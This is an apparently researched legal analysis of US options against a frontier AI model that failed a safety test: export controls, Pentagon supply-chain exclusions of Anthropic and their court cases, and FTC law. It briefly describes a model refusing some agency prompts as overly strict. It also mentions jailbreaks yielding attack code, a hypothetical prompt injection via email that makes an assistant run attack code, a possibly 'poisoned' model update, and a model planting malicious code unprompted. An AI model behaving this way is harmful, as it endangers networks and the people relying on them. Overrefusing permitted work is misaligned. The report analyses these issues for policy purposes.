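The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses as well as military or similar ones. The act has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, whereas the Defense Production Act does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no license. Whether an export needs one depends on the item,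 the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

The U.S. Code defines "export" more broadly than everyday speech does. It covers sending a commodity, software or technology out of the country "in any manner". It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. For example, if a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, it has exported the code to Canada.

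The act also covers reexports, from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which it defines as changes of user or use within the same foreign country. The term does not include sales within the United States.

BIS usually changes its rules by publishing them. It can instead use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that the company needs a license for specified exports, starting immediately. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. A person who willfully violates the act can go to prison for up to 20 years.

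Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The lawyer Brian Egan explained in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that these letters normally concern particular trading partners and often come before a public rule. Egan wrote before the contents of the Anthropic letter were known, and he discussed Commerce's power over exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick instead cited section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, on foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Egan's observation that the order was unprecedentedly broad still holds.

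Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something the law controls. That depends on what kind of item a model is, and on whether a customer who uses it over the internet receives the item.

### Is a model "technology"?

The act defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". A model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, come closest to fitting this definition. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

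Lutnick's order applied to the models themselves, not just their weights, which Mayer Brown describes as a first. The firm adds that the letter did not name the item that the models were supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use. The government could point out that the regulations list "models" among the forms technology can take, but that word has been there since at least 1996, when it plainly did not refer to AI.

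Government lawyers might do better to call the model software, which is also an item under the act. But they would then lose part of the order, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code, not object code, the machine-readable form in which software normally runs. If a court treated a finished model like object code, Commerce could restrict sending it abroad but could not stop a foreign national from using it in the United States. The emerging technology provision would also be harder to use, since it applies to "technology".

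Rozenshtein raises the possibility of treating the model's answers as the controlled item instead. The regulations already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that tells a user how to build or use such a tool could itself count as controlled technology. This theory fits the danger best, since attackers want the answers and don't need the weights. But Lutnick imposed his requirement on all use of the two models, including a request for a recipe from someone in Toronto. To defend that scope, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

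### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Germany uses Fable 5, she sends a question to a data center and gets an answer back, but she never receives the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated this kind of remote access to software as a service outside its control, not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

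A 2016 BIS rule also works against the government. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said then that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it, because nothing has yet been revealed. A subscriber who could ask Fable for attack code, but has not, seems to have only potential access.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The developer would argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. That argument has some force, but Congress also passes laws to settle doubts. The three opinions are better evidence because they show how BIS itself read the law.

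The government has some reasonable answers. Under the statute, "export" *includes* sending an item abroad and releasing technology, which suggests that the list is incomplete. The advisory opinions can be changed, and they dealt with ordinary cloud software, which does not write new attack tools for its users. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to control.

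Officials could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough use of a model amounts to copying it, giving access is more like handing over the technology than the 2014 opinion assumed. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that BIS does not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code, slowly and imperfectly. Distillation is a better reason for limiting bulk use by suspicious accounts than for banning all foreigners. It also has little to do with the jailbreak, since an attacker who has got past the safeguards can use the answers directly.

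The developer has the better argument on whether access to the model is an export. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the meaning of "export" for itself, and BIS would have to explain why it was reversing a position it had held for more than a decade. The government has the stronger argument on specific answers. If a model sends attack code to a user in Moscow, that code has left the United States, whether or not access to the model counts as an export.

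### The emerging technology ground

Section 4817 was the more promising of Lutnick's two grounds because it is not limited to particular countries. It requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text in the U.S. Code expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress had is-informed letters in mind. Congress required licenses at least for exports to countries under a US embargo and let the secretary go further.

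But this power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under subsection (a), several departments choose the technologies, drawing on intelligence and outside advice. They must consider how a control would affect development of the technology in the United States and whether it would keep the technology out of foreign hands. They must also allow a period for public comment.

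Kessler testified that the Anthropic letter went through no interagency review and that none was required. Review may not be required for most is-informed letters, which rest on other rules, but his answer is much weaker for a letter that cites section 4817, because Congress wrote the interagency process into that statute. Two of the House members' questions to Lutnick were about the lack of interagency review.

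The government's best reply is that an interim control would be pointless if officials had to wait for comments first. It could add that Commerce invited comments on AI in 2018, when it published a list of technologies it might control. But that list named only candidates and covered AI in very general terms. A judge would probably want some record that the departments had identified this kind of model, even if the comments came later.

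The secretary also may not use section 4817 to control technology described in section 1702(b), which contains the emergency powers act's exception for "informational materials." A developer could therefore make the same argument about text and code against a section 4817 control that it would make against an emergency order. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats the exception as a limit on sanctions that export regulations lack, which is true of most export rules but not of section 4817. The exception does not protect some material that older export laws controlled, so government lawyers could argue that it does not cover the developer's text or code.

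The act's statement of policy would also weaken the government's case. It calls for export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. Lutnick signed his order three days after a commercial launch, and it applied to customers in every country. A court might not enforce the policy statement directly, but it could use it to decide how broadly to read the rest of the act.

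### The military intelligence ground

The other ground is a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under it, BIS may tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be used for military intelligence in certain countries or go to their military-intelligence agencies. The countries are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few others, such as Iran and North Korea.

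The rule defines a military-intelligence *use* narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of an intelligence agency. Using a chatbot to break into a hospital's network does not obviously qualify. The government has a much stronger argument under the part of the rule about *users*, which names agencies such as Russia's GRU that would have an obvious interest in a model that finds software flaws. Mayer Brown, which is skeptical of the order overall, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

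A worldwide ban is harder to justify on that basis. The government would stress the word "diversion". A ban that applied only to Russia would accomplish little, because a Russian officer can open an account in Germany, pay with a German card and type his questions in English. BIS can therefore reasonably require licenses for sales to friendly countries when the goods are likely to be diverted from there, and access to an online model is easier to divert than any machine part.

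This supports a ban on unvetted foreign customers, but gives much weaker support to a ban on everyone who is not American. The order covered British government agencies, Japanese banks and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that officials had assessed the risk of diversion for any of them. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted the engineers and the foreign staff of approved organizations. A challenger would say that he could have done so from the start. It is also odd to describe all access by all foreigners as "specific exports."

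Under the rule, BIS reviews license applications "with a presumption of denial". That presumption makes sense for Russian military intelligence but very little sense for a Canadian law firm. Even under the ordinary procedures, agencies can take up to 90 days to decide an application.

Another Commerce regulation might have fit better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) restricted what Americans may do *in support of* foreign military intelligence. Because that rule covers conduct, the government could apply it to a service without first proving that using a model is an export. Commerce could use it to stop Anthropic from serving the GRU, or accounts the company knew to be fronts for the GRU, but not to ban service to the rest of the world.

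### Whom an export order reaches

| Who gets the model, and how | Position under export law |
|---|---|
| A customer abroad uses it online | Covered only if remote access, or the answer, is an export |
| A foreign national in the US uses it online | Covered only if use releases technology to that person |
| The developer's foreign staff in the US work with the weights | The clearest case of a deemed export, if the weights are controlled technology |
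| A US citizen or permanent resident uses it in the US | Not covered |
| Anyone downloads weights already published without restrictions | Generally not covered |

Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June even though the order allowed them to use it, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and any mistake could have been a crime. Checking addresses would not have been enough, since foreign nationals live and work in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many businesses build a model into their sales or coding software, which then sends it requests automatically. Anthropic might know that its customer was a company in Ohio without knowing that the request came from an engineer in India.

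Lutnick may have wanted the models off the market altogether. According to a reporter's post copied in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the ban meant the model could not be available, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." This is a secondhand account of a private conversation, but if it is accurate, it would help a challenger argue that Lutnick had used an export power to stop a domestic sale.

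A developer that prepared in advance could have kept its American business by selling only to people whose citizenship or residence it had verified, requiring corporate customers to do the same for their staff, and keeping foreign employees away from the model. Such a release would involve no export, but it would be expensive, and for a company with many foreign researchers it might be close to impossible. Rozenshtein notes that an order of this kind can even lock out the engineers needed to repair the safeguards. But an export order works as a domestic ban only because these measures are expensive and difficult, and they will become less so as identity checks improve.

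Export controls mostly don't apply to open models, whose weights are public, for a different reason. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published technology and software. This exemption fits well when a model's files are on a public website. It seems unlikely to cover Fable, because the public could use Fable but could not obtain a copy of it, though the *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption because Fable was so widely available.

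Before publication, officials could argue that the weights were still a controlled item and that uploading them would be an export. The developer would answer that the exception exists to protect the act of publishing, and it would also have a free speech argument. After publication, a letter would come too late, so export law is weakest against a developer that has given up control of its model. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a published model, could already produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, foreign attackers could have used a published model for this the whole time the June order was in effect.

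### What Commerce has said since

Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409. He was saying fairly openly that BIS could use export orders to enforce the voluntary framework.

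Commerce could write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests using category 0Y521 of the control list, where BIS can place an item temporarily while it works out a permanent listing. BIS would have to publicly describe the technical features that bring a model under control. Every developer could then see whether its own model qualified, which would answer part of the House members' complaint about unequal treatment. The rule would not settle whether remote access is an export.

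Kessler did not sound eager to write broad new rules. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement, he replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Is-informed letters are confidential, so another developer could receive one without the public knowing. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it.

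### The letter in the ten-day case

BIS could send the developer an is-informed letter on the first of the ten days. In some ways it would be in a better position than in June. Nobody is using the model yet, so an order would cut off no customers. Government testers produced the attack code themselves, so officials would not have to rely on a rival's report or on verbal evidence. They should finish comparing the model with existing ones before they sign anything, because in June Anthropic said within hours that other models could do the same.

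If officials copied the June letter, the launch would probably not happen on time. The developer could challenge the order with good arguments that the ban was too broad and that online access is not an export. But the 2018 act restricts judicial review of export decisions, and ten days is very little time for any lawsuit. Executives facing possible prison terms would be more likely to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

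Officials who wanted an order that could survive in court would instead require a license for the dangerous output, meaning working attack code like the code testers obtained, when it goes to users in the listed countries or to foreign users whose identity the developer has not checked. They would explain which military intelligence agencies might want the code and why. They would exempt the developer's own staff and state what retest result would end the requirement.

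A letter like that would rest on the government's strongest theory, that an answer sent abroad is itself an export. It would also give the developer a reason to repair the safeguard, because each piece of attack code that reached such a user could be a violation. The managers might still launch on schedule and accept the risk, especially if they believed their engineers' claim about account monitoring.

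This developer could also get around either letter by putting off its foreign sales, hiring a company to check identities and opening on the planned date to verified Americans only. It has ten days to do this and no existing users, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to separate Americans from foreigners. The model would launch with its safeguard unimproved, and its customers could include the federal agencies that had planned to buy it.

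## Refusing to buy the model and barring contractors from using it

Federal agencies that planned to buy the model can decide not to. They don't need any power to regulate AI to do this, because they are only deciding how to spend their own budgets. They need more legal authority to formally exclude the developer or to keep its products out of their contractors' work, and neither step stops the developer from selling to everyone else.

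### The government as a customer

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government can choose its suppliers and set its own terms, much as a private buyer can. Steel companies had challenged the minimum wages that the labor secretary required government suppliers to pay. They lost because companies have no legal right to sell to the government on the terms they prefer.

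Congress has since added rules to keep competition for contracts fair. An agency can require a model to pass a safety test, but the requirement has to reflect something the agency needs, and a company that loses the contract can challenge it. A security test for software that will run on the agency's own network should be easy to defend.

The contract can also require the developer to submit each new version for testing, report any jailbreaks it discovers and fix them by a deadline. The Pentagon already tests models before it uses them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, describes how the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model with prompts that imitate the intended work. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not supervise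 the tests. If a model does badly, the Pentagon can decline to deploy it.

A cabinet secretary can quickly add a term to a department's contracts. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A secretary could require a safety-testing clause in the same way. But the clause would bind only companies that sign the contract, and a developer with plenty of private customers can turn the contract down.

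Agencies can also end contracts they have already signed. Most federal contracts let the government do this for its own convenience, without proving that the supplier did anything wrong, as long as it pays for the work done and certain costs.

Debarment is more drastic, because it normally keeps a company out of new contracts across the executive branch. It is meant for suppliers that the government can't trust to perform honestly and competently, such as those that have committed fraud. The company gets notice and a chance to respond. A developer might be debarred for faking its test results, but not for a bad result that it reported truthfully.

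### Two laws for excluding a risky supplier

Congress has passed separate laws for suppliers whose products could compromise government technology. These laws rely on a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts on security grounds. Just Security describes the Pentagon's version as a way to protect the most sensitive military systems by overriding the usual contracting process.

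That version, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of a 2010 law that Congress passed when it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to sabotage. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the head of any executive agency a similar power. An excluded company has 60 days from the notice to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

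| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and a few other Pentagon officials | The head of any executive agency |
| Definition of risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" covered technology |
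| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, after two senior officials jointly find a "significant supply chain risk" |
| Notice | To congressional committees; the statute does not require advance notice to the company | To the company, which gets 30 days to respond, and to Congress |
| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | The agency can act first and hear the company afterwards |
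| Reach | Purchases for national security systems, including through subcontractors | A wider range of the agency's information technology purchases, including through subcontractors |
| Court | A federal district court, under the APA | The D.C. Circuit |

The two statutes differ most in their definitions. One covers an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which suggests a spy or a hacker. Section 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks in the procurement*) covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, which could include an ordinary American supplier acting openly. Section 4713 requires more procedure to compensate for this breadth, but an agency can postpone much of it for "an urgent national security interest."

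Neither law lets an agency punish a contractor for using the excluded product in unrelated private work. A company that builds missile software for the Pentagon might have to keep the product out of that software, but could still use it to answer customers' emails.

### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

The Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic in March 2026. The two resulting court cases are the best guide to how judges would treat an exclusion based on a failed test, although neither involved a failed test. They arose from a dispute over contract terms in which Anthropic wanted more restrictions on its model than the government did.

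Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company would not lift its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible. In February, Hegseth threatened both to invoke the Defense Production Act and to designate Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

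Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon in a post to make the designation, adding that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic received notice of the formal decisions on March 4, and the Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

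The Pentagon had not previously treated Claude as a risk. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The closest thing to a technical complaint in the case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts because its safeguards were too strict for the agency's needs.

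Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The San Francisco case challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post, and the D.C. Circuit case challenged the section 4713 exclusion.

### Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation on August 27. She found that the government's whole justification rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result.

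The memo mainly warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not contradict this but argued that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

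Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, so a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. If a supplier's stubbornness makes it a bad choice, the Pentagon can choose another one.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any, and he left the required explanation out of his letters to six congressional committees. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead. The government admitted procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

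Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in his post. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years without any concern about supply chain risk, and because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

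Courts often give the government more leeway to respond to speech by its employees or contractors. Lin thought this lenient test did not apply, because Trump and Hegseth had gone well beyond ending a contract. She also found that the government would lose under it anyway. Government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. They conceded that no statute authorized it and said he could not have meant it literally.

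Finally, Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic what it suspected and let it reply before designating it a security risk. She relied on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit said the Pentagon owed similar notice to Hesai, which it had labeled a "Chinese military company". The government can act before giving notice in a real emergency, but Lin saw no sign of one.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling still allows the Pentagon to stop using Claude through lawful contracting decisions.

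In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it is a weaker reason to call the supplier a potential saboteur, and it does not explain the ban on private business.

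### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on section 4713

On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its information systems, by its staff or by contractors, posed a risk covered by the statute.

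The judges had been interested from the start in how much control Anthropic keeps over its models. In April, they asked both sides whether the company could affect a model or an update before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. At the May hearing, Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the next one, because AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

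Lin found that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. The best answer was that a military that depends on Claude will need new versions, which Anthropic trains, and that testing might miss a change Anthropic had deliberately hidden in one. But every AI supplier trains its own updates, so the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic depended on treating its objections to certain uses as a sign that it might hide such a change.

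The word "manipulate" in section 4713 makes that case easier to fit within the law, because a supplier can manipulate how a product works without being anyone's enemy. The majority's reading may be very broad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that, under the ruling, officials would have power over every contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

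The majority also accepted the Pentagon's use of the urgent procedure, which let Hegseth exclude Anthropic without first giving it the usual notice and time to respond. Anthropic had also argued that the exclusion punished its speech and denied it due process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas rejected these constitutional claims because he concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

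Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", despite Michael's efforts to show some, and had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department". Her colleagues had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

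### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different statutes. Lin could find under section 3252 that Anthropic was not an "adversary" likely to "subvert" a system, even though the D.C. Circuit found under section 4713 that it was a "person" who might "manipulate" one. Section 4713 also has an urgent procedure, which section 3252 lacks. Only Lin ruled on Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on private dealings, so the D.C. Circuit's decision does not revive either.

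Under the rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the systems and contracts covered by its section 4713 decision. Civilian agencies don't have to follow Trump's order to stop using Claude, and defense contractors can use it in unrelated private work.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts reviewed what the same officials did in the same week, but Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found no violation. Lin was considering a much broader set of punishments, which explains some of the difference. But she also thought the reasons for the formal designation were a pretext, and a court that agreed would have trouble trusting the reasons given for a parallel exclusion signed the same day.

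The disagreement may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the panel or the full court, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, though this ruling does raise questions that affect every federal contractor.

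In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction from March, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin refused to delay her final injunction for even a week, noting that the government had been under the preliminary one for five months without identifying any harm.

### What evidence of a failed test would add

A documented test failure would give the government much of what it lacked in the case before Lin. Officials could show what the flaw was, when they found it and how to reproduce it, instead of relying on a quick memo about trust. If the test report came before the decision, the developer would also have difficulty calling the failure an excuse invented afterwards.

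The report should compare the model with those agencies already use. The Pentagon damaged its case by conceding that Claude was no riskier than its rivals, and a developer could likewise argue that its model is no riskier if a jailbreak works on every model. Officials who couldn't show that one model was riskier would have good reason to improve security everywhere, but not to exclude that model's supplier.

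The government would also have to connect the flaw to its own systems, because both statutes protect technology that the government buys. A model that helps a criminal attack a private hospital is dangerous, but that attack does not sabotage or manipulate anything in a federal network. Testers would have a stronger finding if, for example, they used the model as an agency's email assistant and showed that hidden instructions in a stranger's message could make it write attack code and run it on the agency's network.

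A finding like that fits section 4713 well, since the stranger is manipulating how the product operates. It could also fit section 3252 if the assistant were part of a national security system. That case would be closer to what Congress had in mind in 2010, because the adversary would be an outside hacker instead of the supplier. The developer would reply that all software has flaws and that a fixable bug does not make its maker a supply chain risk. Officials would then need to show that the flaw was unusually serious, or that the developer could not or would not fix it.

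Section 4713 is harder to apply to misaligned behavior because it covers only what a "person" might do. If a model plants malicious code without being directed to, nobody has sabotaged it. The government could argue that an outsider might exploit the tendency, but an agency would take less legal risk by declining to buy the model.

Under either statute, officials would have to consider less intrusive measures and explain why they would not work. An agency might be able to keep the model away from sensitive files, switch off its ability to run code, or stay with the previous version until the developer fixed the new one. Lin found Hegseth's statement that nothing else was available insufficient, and officials with a good test report would still need to address the alternatives.

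#### Why exclusion does not stop a release

Anthropic's case shows how little an exclusion does to keep a model off the market. In April, the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) left the section 4713 exclusion in force while the lawsuit continued. Anthropic still released Fable 5 to the public two months later. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department's export order took the model offline.

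Exclusion can still be expensive. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose half to all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. But much of the threat came from Hegseth's ban on private dealings, which the government could not defend in court. A lawful exclusion would give officials less leverage, especially over a developer with few government customers.

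These restrictions also affect contractors. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade groups told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without following the required process, and that its contradictory instructions placed heavy compliance burdens on their members. A contractor can stop using a model immediately but may not know which parts of its existing software an engineer wrote with the model's help.

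An exclusion may also hurt the government, which loses a tool that could help protect its networks. While Pentagon lawyers were defending Anthropic's exclusion, officials elsewhere in the government were discussing how to use the company's Mythos model for cyber defense. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur.

### The purchase in the ten-day case

On the first day, the agencies that planned to buy the model should pause their orders and tell the developer what retest result would let them go ahead. A pause requires no designation or finding that the company is a threat. The developer could protest if an agency broke the rules of a competition, but it could not force the agency to buy.

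A formal exclusion would add little at this stage. The normal section 4713 procedure gives the company 30 days to respond, so it would finish well after the launch. Officials could invoke the urgent exception, and the D.C. Circuit has now approved its use, but in that case the military already relied on Claude during what the court called "an active military conflict". No agency is using the new model yet, and each can keep it off its systems by not installing it. Lin found no urgency about future Claude models for the same reason.

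An agency's contractors could start using the model on government work as soon as it goes on sale. The agency could amend its contracts to bar that use until the model passes a retest. It would have to negotiate the change or rely on a clause that lets it set security requirements, and it should not restrict contractors' use of the model in their other business.

A large customer might also offer the developer a bigger contract to delay the public launch. But if officials threatened to cut the developer off from all federal work for refusing to change what it sold to private customers, a court could see that as an attempt to regulate the company disguised as a purchasing decision.

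The written reasons should deal only with the model. The developer will probably tell reporters that the test was unfair, and an angry official may want to cite those interviews as proof that the company can't be trusted. In Anthropic's case, that kind of reasoning helped persuade Lin that the government was punishing criticism.

The developer might fix the safeguard to win the orders back, particularly if private customers asked why the government had stopped buying. If it decided it could do without federal customers, it would launch on schedule. The agencies would have kept the flaw out of their own systems, but an attacker could buy access on launch day and use the model against them.

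## Consumer protection, sector regulators and state laws

A developer that sells an AI model has to follow the same consumer protection law as any other business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal statute. Other agencies regulate particular products, such as medical devices and cars, and three states have passed laws specifically about frontier models.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

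Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision to buy or use the product. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed.

A failed test can therefore be good evidence. If a developer's website says its model won't write working attack code, and testers get it to do so, the FTC can argue that the claim is false. The FTC could do little with a claim like "we take safety seriously", which is too vague to disprove.

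A published promise can become enforceable in the same way. For years, the FTC has sued companies that broke their own privacy policies. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency could also enforce the promises developers made in the White House's September safety pact. That seems right for specific promises, such as hiring independent auditors, if the FTC can show that they mattered to customers. This would be easier to show for a bank choosing a model than for someone using a free chatbot.

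But this gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, which makes a deception case much harder unless customers had already bought the product because of the promise.

### When a release is unfair

The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is fairly easy to show that a hospital's patients can't avoid an attack by someone else's AI model. Weighing the benefits is harder, because the same model also helps thousands of programmers and the people defending the hospital.

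The developer would argue that the criminals cause the injury. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected a similar defense from a company whose website let fraudsters create checks on other people's bank accounts. But that company had kept the service running through years of complaints, whereas an unreleased model has not yet led to any injuries.

The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, has argued for a narrow reading of unfairness. In 2024 the agency settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, who was a commissioner but not yet chair, dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson objected to penalizing a developer for other people's potential misuse of a general-purpose tool, and the FTC vacated the Rytr order under his leadership in late 2025.

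Ferguson has since sounded tougher, endorsing the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Officials could try to distinguish Rytr by arguing that working attack code has fewer innocent uses than a product review, but a developer's lawyers would still cite the dissent.

### What the FTC can obtain

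The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony with a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The agency doesn't need proof that the company broke the law to issue one. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

Most cases that go further end in a consent order, a settlement that often lasts 20 years. A developer could agree to regular outside testing, or to retest a safeguard before making claims about it. The terms need to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security program, because the order didn't say what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" could fail for the same reason.

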